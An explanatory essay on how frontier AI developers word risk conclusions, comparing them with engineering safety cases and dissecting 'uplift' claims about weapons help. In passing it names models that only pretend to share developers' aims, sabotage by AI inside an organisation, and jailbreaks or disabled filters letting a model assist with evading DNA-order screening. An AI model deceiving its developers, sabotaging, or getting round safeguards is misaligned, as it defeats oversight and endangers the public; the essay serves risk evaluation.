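# Vague top-level claims in frontier AI risk reports

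## What frontier AI risk reports conclude

A frontier AI risk report is a document in which a developer of highly capable, general-purpose AI models states how dangerous those models are. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all publish them, usually when they release a model, under titles such as "system card", "model card" or "Risk Report". Anthropic's recent ones run from roughly 100 to 250 pages. The dangers covered include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act against their developers' wishes or greatly speed up AI research. For each danger, the developer gives a short conclusion, such as that the risk is "very low" or that the model falls short of some level of ability. This conclusion is the top-level claim, which the evidence and argument in the report are meant to support.

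### Frameworks and thresholds

Developers write these reports under safety frameworks, which are policies they set for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require developers to publish one.

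The core of a framework is its capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or further analysis. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and use them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter package of safeguards aimed mainly at this danger, including automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers.

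Such a threshold is described in words, and no test measures it directly. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026, calling its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished.

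Developers can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2026 for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and described the new wording as a clarification. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't.

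### Evaluations and elicitation

To decide whether a model crosses a threshold, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the usual process. Staff test several snapshots of the model during training. They collect scores from automated tests, results from uplift trials (which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with some alternative), and findings from outside experts who try to get dangerous help from it. Subject specialists write up their findings, and colleagues comment on them. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then makes the final determination by judging this mixed evidence, without a formula for turning the scores into a conclusion.

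Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine automated tests with expert probing, and that much of the testing stays inside the companies that build the models.

A model may score low on an evaluation because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it involves tools, prompts, repeated attempts and ample computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in the public log of changes to its policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the tester keeps the best answer. The company believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but a reader who saw only the scores would not have known that these techniques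 were missing.

Once models score near the top of a test, the test is saturated. It can no longer show that they lack the ability being tested, or which of two strong models is more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident" in its August assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

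### Risk Reports and system cards

Anthropic publishes two main kinds of document, whose conclusions differ in scope. A system card accompanies a model's release and covers that model, while a Risk Report covers the company. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes a new one every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has a section on the reports' scope, contents, redactions and outside review.

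Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series, covers every model the company runs, including those it uses only internally, and assesses safeguards as well as abilities. It has a section for each of four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models inside an organisation, and automated research and development. For each danger, Anthropic sets out to assess both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. These two risks can differ widely, so readers need to know which one the word "low" describes.

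Because of its wider scope, the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed and assessed "Model 2", which no system card covered. The model was somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, and the company had no plans to offer it externally. But cyber attacks are not among the four dangers. Anthropic reports its cyber results in system cards, and thezvi thought it odd to omit them from the risk report.

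Outsiders check some of this work. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It later issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to amend the public text along the lines discussed there. METR staff also reviewed part of the August report, in what Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call a relatively lightweight review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their text, though it redacted nothing. A review on those terms can test whether the argument is coherent but can do little to test whether the underlying results are right.

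### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a man claims that the ice on the village pond will bear a skater this afternoon. His evidence is that he drilled a hole near the middle and measured twelve centimetres of clear ice. His argument is that ten centimetres of clear ice will carry an adult, the ice is thinnest near the middle, and the air will stay below freezing until dark. A friend who doubts him can drill by the reeds or check the forecast. If she finds four centimetres by the reeds, the ice is not thinnest near the middle, and nobody should skate. If he had said only that the ice was "in decent shape", she could not have proved him wrong by drilling.

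Engineers in dangerous industries write this reasoning down in full as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators and operators have the longest history with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the United Kingdom's nuclear industry in 1965, and lists car-making, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that adopted them later. Engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of service. They have strict rules for wording its top-level claim.

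The idea reached frontier AI in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues and, separately, Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases. Both groups cited the method's use in other industries as the reason. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda the same year. Its researchers later drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyber attacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their frameworks.

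Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases leave out much of the method used in fields such as aviation. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and rely on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published example that supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Some AI researchers doubt the whole approach. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence than on building a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which engineers collect throughout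 development.

Most risk reports are more loosely structured than a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest in form, at least in its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. That section has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, under one overall assessment, so a critic can attack a particular step. But the steps are worded in degrees ("unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "low"), so they are vague in the same way as the top-level claim.

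### Four kinds of conclusion

Top-level claims in frontier AI risk reports fall into four kinds. A reader can ask of each claim what somebody would have to observe for it to be false.

**The model is below a threshold.** In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the model had CB-1 capabilities, which concern known kinds of weapons, "but not CB-2 capabilities", which concern novel ones. A team using the model to do what the CB-2 threshold describes would be a counterexample, but nobody is going to run that experiment. The claim rests on weaknesses that Anthropic observed in testing and considered disqualifying. If a later model lacked those weaknesses, the claim would lose that support, but whether the verdict would change depends on how Anthropic interprets the threshold.

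**The threshold cannot be ruled out.** OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because, in the words of Axios, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This statement is about what the developer knows, so it would have been true that day whether Astra later failed or succeeded at every attack it was set. It can still be useful, since here it led a company to hold back. This kind of conclusion is also closer to a below-threshold one than it looks. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, and in the next sentence wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

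**The model is no more capable than an earlier one.** Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model", which was then Claude Mythos Preview. This is the easiest of the four kinds of claim to check, at least in part, because evaluators can give both models the same tests and compare the results. But it doesn't state how dangerous the earlier model was, so the reader must go back to an older document, whose conclusion may no longer hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as having "very low" alignment risk (the risk of harm from misaligned behaviour). By September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of that risk to "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cyber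 evaluations.

**The overall risk is low.** *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe. The summary table of the February 2026 Risk Report gives "Very low but not negligible" for two of its four dangers, "Very low" for automated research, and "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. Anthropic had announced the series as reports that "quantify risk", but none of these verdicts includes a number. After Anthropic discovered that it had run a large volume of contractors' conversations with its bioweapon filters off, it revised its February verdict from "very low" to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The wording leaves unclear how bad a discovery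 would have to be to make "low" false as well.

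## What engineers require of a top-level safety claim

Nobody can show that an aircraft is safe in general, because one that is safe for carrying passengers between large airports may be unsafe on a gravel strip. Under the definition that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 2007 in Defence Standard 00-56, a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in Feakins and colleagues).

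Before evidence can count against a top-level safety claim, its author has to name a hazard (what could do harm), a context (the conditions under which the claim should hold) and a tolerability level (how much risk is acceptable). Engineers have rules or established practices for all three.

### Hazard, context and tolerability level

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as fuel in an aircraft's wing, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers start by defining the system and its surroundings and listing the hazards, well before they ask whether the system is safe enough. AI researchers instead use the term "threat model" for an account of how a model could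 come to do harm. Feakins and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to a hazardous event.

Many engineers set out their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments that comes from the University of York. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014, according to Feakins and colleagues. Each claim sits in a box called a goal, with the goals that support it underneath and the evidence at the bottom. The Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG) maintains the notation's official definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). A goal has to be a proposition, which *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a formal version of the standard's rules, describes as "a true or false statement". "The fire detectors cover every engine bay" can therefore be a goal, but "Fire protection" can't, because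 it is neither true nor false.

The engineer puts context in a separate box attached to the goal. According to *Goal structuring notation*, a guide from Adelard, a company that sells safety-case software, the context might give the scope of the system or the job that the engineer assumes it will do. The goal is then a true or false claim about the system under those conditions only.

Engineers need a tolerability level because they can rarely remove a hazard completely. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive spill, because it can't work without radioactive material. Engineers remove the hazards they can and make the rest less likely or less harmful. Regulators, users and developers must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In some industries the limit is a number. British regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the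 owner of a risk may stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues admit that it is difficult to set a tolerable level for AI using a standard risk assessment. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no probability would be low enough to make the risk tolerable.

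### A worked example

Suppose a railway manager claims that a level crossing is safe. He may be honest, but an inspector can't test the claim because he hasn't said what would make it false. If she reports that a cyclist slipped on the wet rails, he can reply that he was talking about collisions. If she reports that a train went through with the barriers up, he can reply that the road was empty and nobody was hurt.

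So the manager names the hazardous event in his claim. He now claims that no train will reach the crossing while the barriers are up. The inspector can check this by comparing the barriers' log with the train times, and a single train passing raised barriers would refute the claim, whether or not a car was on the road. The cyclist's fall is outside this claim, so the manager needs a separate one to cover it. But he has promised too much, because he has ruled out every failure forever, including failures in conditions he never considered.

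Next the manager adds the context that trains run at no more than 100 km/h and a technician inspects the equipment every month. The speed matters because a sensor one kilometre up the line triggers the barriers, which need 30 seconds to warn drivers and close. A train at 100 km/h covers that kilometre in 36 seconds. A train at 160 km/h would cover it in less than 23 and arrive before the barriers were down. The inspector now has a reason to check train speeds and maintenance records, which had no obvious bearing on the earlier versions of the claim. If the railway buys faster trains, the manager's claim doesn't become false, but it no longer covers the crossing, and he has to make a new case before those trains run.

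Finally, the manager adds a tolerability level, claiming that the failure will happen at any one crossing no more than once in 1,000 years on average. One failure is no longer enough to refute the claim, but several close together could be. If the railway has 200 identical crossings and each fails at the maximum rate he allows, there should be one failure every five years on average. If failures are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is about one in 900. An inspector who counted three would have good reason to reject the claim, and the manager could not defend it by saying that three is a small number.

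This last version is also much harder to support. Suppose the Mill Lane crossing is new and the railway watches it for a year before opening the road. Even if the crossing failed once every ten years on average, a hundred times more often than the manager allows, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no failure in that year. A year without failures therefore can't show that the crossing is good enough. The manager needs reasons based on the design, such as the fact that the barriers fall under their own weight when the power goes off.

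### Arguing from hazards through a system's life

Feakins and colleagues made the same point when they compared AI models with aircraft engines. They want developers to start with hazards rather than tests of a finished model, and to record what they did about each hazard throughout the system's life.

They sketch how this might work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model can help with such weapons partly because its training data included text about them, and there is too much data to remove all such text. The developer therefore trains the model further on human ratings of its answers to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the training on human ratings may have made the model more inclined to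 flatter its users. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept these risks. A critic who reads the record can object to a particular step, which is impossible if the developer has published only test scores and a verdict.

Feakins and colleagues object when AI researchers assess the stages of a model's life separately, because they think the stages affect each other too much. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focused on the decision to deploy a model and on a limited "deployment window" after it. Other researchers have suggested a separate safety case for the first stage of training.

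Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it does billions of dollars of damage or kills thousands of people. Feakins and colleagues ask whether accidentally training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could do damage on that scale, and who should decide.

Developers could immediately adopt part of this advice by recording why they filtered their training data and what difference the filtering made. But the comparison with engines is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can often calculate what a thicker fan blade will do before anybody makes one, while AI developers mostly find out what a change in training has done by testing the model afterwards. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods used in safety engineering to struggle with such unpredictable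 systems. Even a safety case that covered a model's whole life would probably rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

### An AI claim under the engineers' rules

The most detailed attempt to fit AI tests into a structure of this kind is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which covers cyber attacks. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk, even without safeguards. Its claim about this risk is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

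The developer splits the top-level claim in two, one part for conventional attacks and one for novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a "technical non-expert" (perhaps a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks available) looks for weaknesses in the computers that run a country's power or water supply. The developer claims that the model could not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", somebody with one to three years' professional experience. Since nobody can test that directly, the developer sets the model puzzles in which it must break into a computer and find a hidden string of characters. The lowest-level claim is that the model did not score above the apprentices' baseline. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model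 that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

A single score above the baseline makes the lowest claim false, so this half of the template does name a hazard in a form that evidence can count against.

The template leaves the context and the tolerability level mostly blank. Goemans and colleagues write that a real safety case should give more detail about the deployment, such as whether the developer is releasing the model in stages and whether users can download it. (Once people have copies, the developer can't take the model offline.) They deliberately leave "unacceptable" without a number because they think nobody can yet reliably check an AI system against a numerical limit, and a number would suggest more rigour than the method has. They consider the choice of limit a value judgement for somebody else to make. They also concede that upper claims "tend to be vague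 and not directly provable". Blanks are reasonable in a template, but a developer who copied the top-level claim without filling them in would have a claim that almost nothing could refute.

The half about novel attacks, that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", is less well supported. This is the claim that Feakins and colleagues criticised for resting directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. An argument would have had to explain how these measures establish "no risk", which they don't. At best they show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and limit the damage, which is a weaker claim and assumes that such attacks could happen.

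Goemans and colleagues define novel and conventional attacks in a way that seems to leave some attacks out. Novel attacks are possible future ones that use speculative AI abilities and "currently unknown methods", and the paper accepts that developers may be unable to test for them. Conventional attacks use techniques that are well understood and currently observed. The paper says that the two kinds are opposites, so by logic they cover every attack. But an attack that researchers have described in print and nobody has yet carried out seems to be neither, since its method is known but not currently observed.

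In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader could be in the template's conclusions, and they report that they too sometimes had difficulty interpreting the precise meaning of its words. They don't say which words, though elsewhere they write that a decision-maker would need definitions of "system" and "unacceptable risk", and they warn against giving "uplift" a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the lower ones. They were sympathetic readers who had a table of definitions and advice from Buhl and Hilton, two of the people who wrote the template. A member of the public who reads "no unacceptable risk" in a company's report has much less help interpreting it.

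### Are engineers' own claims any clearer?

Engineering safety cases often claim at the top level only that a system is "acceptably safe to operate", without specifying a hazard or a level of risk, so an AI developer might object that engineers' own claims are vague too. Feakins and colleagues offer an example safety case for frontier AI whose top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". This goal is no more precise than most of what AI companies publish. It doesn't specify a time period or how much a system would have to contribute to a catastrophe to have led to it.

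Engineers reply that nobody should read the top-level claim alone, because the context attached to it defines its terms and the claims below it supply the detail. Feakins and colleagues give an example in which the goal is split into two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction. They note that a full safety case would need others. Each event is addressed by claims about what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each claim.

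This is a good reply if the failure of a lower-level claim leaves the top-level claim unsupported. Some engineers make that an explicit rule. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt some part of the argument. If a doubt turns out to be justified, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer then has to change the system or the argument. A specific finding can therefore remove the support for even a vague top-level claim such as "acceptably safe".

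Barrett and colleagues show how much content the lower claims can supply by filling in the "no risk of novel cyberattacks" branch with figures made up for illustration. They suppose that the developer would need at most seven days to deal with a new kind of attack: one to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. They add a claim that no past attack of a new kind did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The wording at the top is as sweeping as before, but there is now plenty to check. They themselves point to novel attacks that went undetected for many weeks, and to the possibility that managers under pressure would ignore the shutdown plan. Either could sink the argument. (They also suggest putting a probability and an amount of harm into the top-level claim itself.)

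Spelling out the steps also shows how quickly doubt builds up. The seven-day claim depends on seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent and a reader has the same confidence p in each, the reader's confidence in the whole is p⁷. Being 95% sure of the whole would then require being 99.3% sure of each component. With illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90% for the components, confidence in the whole was about 17%, and a more cautious method of adding up the doubts gave zero. These calculations covered only a small fragment of the full argument.

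These percentages measure confidence in an argument, not the level of risk in the claim. The railway manager could be 95% sure that his barriers fail no more than once in 1,000 years. A developer that reports "low risk" also has not said how sure it is that the risk is low.

Few engineers take the percentages literally, and they are right not to. The calculation gives a thorough argument a lower score simply for having more steps, and the components aren't independent, since several may depend on the same staff and budget. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their own figures mainly for comparing versions of an argument. Still, the calculation reveals doubts that a one-line claim such as "poses no risk" would hide.

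Context is harder to specify for AI than for most machines. An aircraft has a stated role, but a frontier model is usually released widely to many people who can use it in an open-ended way, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes, and a context that broad excludes very little. The context is narrower when another company builds the model into a product. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) works through the case of an imaginary robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. It concludes that the firm would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, on which the firm could build its own, and that frontier developers don't currently make these available.

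A safety case with all the required parts is also of little help if nobody has thought hard about what goes in them. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who wrote it had failed to recognise the danger of fuel meeting hot pipework, which destroyed the aircraft. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they had left many of the hazards on their list unresolved. Feakins and colleagues take from the review the term "paper safety", for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a conclusion people have already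 reached. A reader could have discovered the unfinished work by reading the list of hazards carefully, but not from the top-level claim.

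## Uplift: help for whom, with what task, compared with what

Developers' conclusions about biological and chemical weapons often turn on uplift, or how much a model helps people with a task. "The model provides no significant uplift" sounds like a description of the model, but it is a comparison, and nobody can check it until its author has filled in five blanks:

- the actor (who is getting the help)
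- the task
- the baseline (what people would use instead)
- the measure of success
- the state of the model (which safeguards are on, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability)

Suppose a company says that its chatbot provides no uplift in tuning pianos. This is true for a professional tuner, who can already do it without help, but false for beginners, because 2 in 20 succeed with a library book and 12 in 20 succeed with the book and the chatbot. With the book and last year's chatbot, 11 in 20 beginners already succeeded, so the new version provides hardly any uplift over the old one. If the task is replacing a broken string, which takes manual practice, the chatbot may not help even beginners. If the company measures hours spent, it may find that beginners take just as long as before. And if a filter stops the chatbot from discussing pianos, it provides no uplift to anyone.

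OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), specifies an actor, a task and a baseline in its definition of "High" capability for biological and chemical weapons. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The task is creating known biological or chemical threats, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The definition gives no measure of the help beyond requiring that it be "meaningful". It also doesn't mention safeguards, although OpenAI writes elsewhere in the framework that it tests for the full extent of a model's abilities.

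A developer can also leave out the comparison when it restates its own threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, gives the High threshold as whether the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This wording omits the 2021 baseline. The omission didn't affect the outcome in this case, because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence either way and applied its High safeguards as a precaution. But a reader with only that sentence couldn't tell whether "help" meant help beyond a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

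### How the actor and the measure change the answer

Anthropic has described Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, in two ways that seem to conflict. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the company gave the model stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. A year later, Anthropic said Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user carry out dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

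Both statements can be true, because a beginner can learn much more from a model than a trained virologist can. The tasks also differ a little, since research is only one part of making a weapon. Shortening the second statement to "Opus 4 provided no meaningful uplift in biology" would make it contradict the first.

The possible actors vary widely. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", which have laboratories and staff that a science graduate working alone lacks. A model could be useless to such a programme and still be very useful to the graduate. It could also help the programme but not the graduate, if only an expert could follow its advice.

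An unclear measure can make a claim ambiguous even when the author has specified everything else. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After comments from readers, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April it reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant the rate of improvement. The two could differ greatly, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't automatically double when researchers become twice as productive.

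### With and without safeguards

Changing a model's safeguards can move the measured uplift from one end of the scale to the other. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risk, describes tests on several versions of one OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions differed only in their safeguards. One test measured whether the model would help somebody get around the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

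The version with no biological safeguards refused none of the requests and scored 69.8%. SecureBio also tested a version in which OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen requests and answers, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. That version refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards also refused every request.

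The claim "This model provides uplift" is therefore true of the version without safeguards but, on this test, false of the public version. Readers need both results. The score without safeguards shows what could happen if somebody stole the model or got past its safeguards. SecureBio points out that users may do the latter with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), and that a developer may switch the filters off for trusted customers. The score with safeguards is a better guide to what an ordinary user can get, though only for the kinds of request the testers tried.

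A report on one model can leave it unclear which model is helping the user. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. But the safeguards pass questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Unless the filter misses a question, the user gets whatever help Opus 5 would give. To know how much uplift Fable 5 provides in practice, a reader would also need the assessment of Opus 5 and the filter's failure rate.

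OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the ability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to elicit it. On that reasoning, a finding of "no uplift" holds only for the prompts and tools the testers used.

### The Opus 4 planning trial

Anthropic filled in all five blanks when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It asked participants to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon and gave them up to two days. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, adds that the groups had 8 to 10 people each, that the participants were contractors from the firms SepalAI and Mercor, and that the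 consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no such trial for the six other developers in its comparison, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Anthropic reports that participants who had Opus 4 received "much higher scores" than the control group and that their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. This is good evidence that the model helped these people write better plans. But Anthropic needed a conclusion about people making and using a weapon, which differs from what the trial tested in several ways, including the task.

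The trial differs from a real attack most in its task. Anthropic calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attempt also depends on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. The baseline also differs, because a person planning an attack in 2025 could have used other companies' AI models as well as the internet. The trial therefore probably overstates how much Claude would have helped him. Participants used a model without safeguards, so an ordinary user would have received less help than they did. But somebody with a real motive might work for months, and the two-day trial may have been too short to show how much a model could help him.

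A plan that scores 60 on a rubric isn't necessarily three times as likely to work as one that scores 20. Suppose any critical failure ruins a plan. If a model cuts the average number of critical failures from six to three but every plan still has at least one, no more plans would work than before, and a report that gives only the 50% reduction would overstate how much the model helped. If the model cuts the average from one to zero, all the plans might work.

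### A fivefold gain can be large or tiny

If a model raises people's success rate at a task from 20% to 100%, they become five times as likely to succeed. The same is true if it raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. But among 1,000 people who try, the first increase produces 800 extra successes and the second produces four.

If *p* is the success rate with the baseline and *q* is the success rate with the model, the ratio is *q*/*p* and the difference is *q* − *p*. Estimating the extra harm requires the difference, because the expected number of extra successes is the number of people who try multiplied by *q* − *p*. Even a few extra successes may be far too many if each causes an epidemic, but readers can judge that only if the developer has published both rates.

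A ratio such as "five times" may not hold when the starting chance of success is different. One reason is that if a fraction *p* of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 1/*p*. If 80% succeed without it, the model can make people at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed. Ratios are still tempting because nobody knows how likely a real attack is to succeed, and a ratio seems to apply whatever that likelihood is.

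That ceiling may have affected a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight people did basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but noted that everybody did surprisingly well, even without Claude. The sample was small, and a model has little room to help with a task that people can already do. Anthropic instead took the result to mean that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. If so, the model's help with information would matter more, and a result of "no uplift" would be a reason for some concern.

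Ratios also change when a task has several steps. Suppose a project has four independent steps, and a beginner has a 25% chance of completing each one. His chance of completing all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If a model doubles his chance at every step, his chance of finishing rises to 0.5⁴, or about 6.3%, which is 16 times as high, but a trial of any single step would show a ratio of only two. If the model doubles his chance at only one step, his chance of finishing rises to about 0.8%, and a trial of that step would also show a ratio of two. A developer that tests only the easiest step to test can therefore underestimate the uplift or overestimate its importance, and can't tell which from the ratio alone.

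### What developers compare their models with

The choice of baseline varies between companies and within them:

| Developer | Claim or test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | "Critical" (higher) threshold for the same weapons | None stated |
| OpenAI | "High" threshold for AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
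| OpenAI | Lowest risk tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Publicly available information or search engines |
| Anthropic | Weapons-planning trials, 2025 | Basic internet resources |
| Anthropic | Threshold for automated AI research, February 2026 | The pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic | One of the two assessments in its February 2026 Risk Report | The risk that other developers' models already pose |
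| Anthropic | System card for Claude Opus 4.8 | Its own most capable earlier model |

One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger closely is that the outcome should be "net new", meaning that people couldn't achieve it with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as its example of this baseline. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline excludes nearly all the help that people have had from chatbots. That makes sense for a company that wants to measure the effect of frontier AI as a whole.

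The 2021 baseline may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still using the High threshold in November, when it determined that both of its GPT-6.2 models met it for biological and chemical weapons (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

OpenAI's governance framework uses two baselines in the same table. A model belongs in Tier 1, the lowest, if it gives "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Search engines now often answer questions with AI-generated text, so a new model could offer a novice little more than today's search engines do but far more than anything available in 2021. That model would fit both descriptions, and OpenAI would have to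 choose a tier on some other ground. The examples listed for Tier 2 don't resolve the overlap, because they include information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the "open internet" but give no year.

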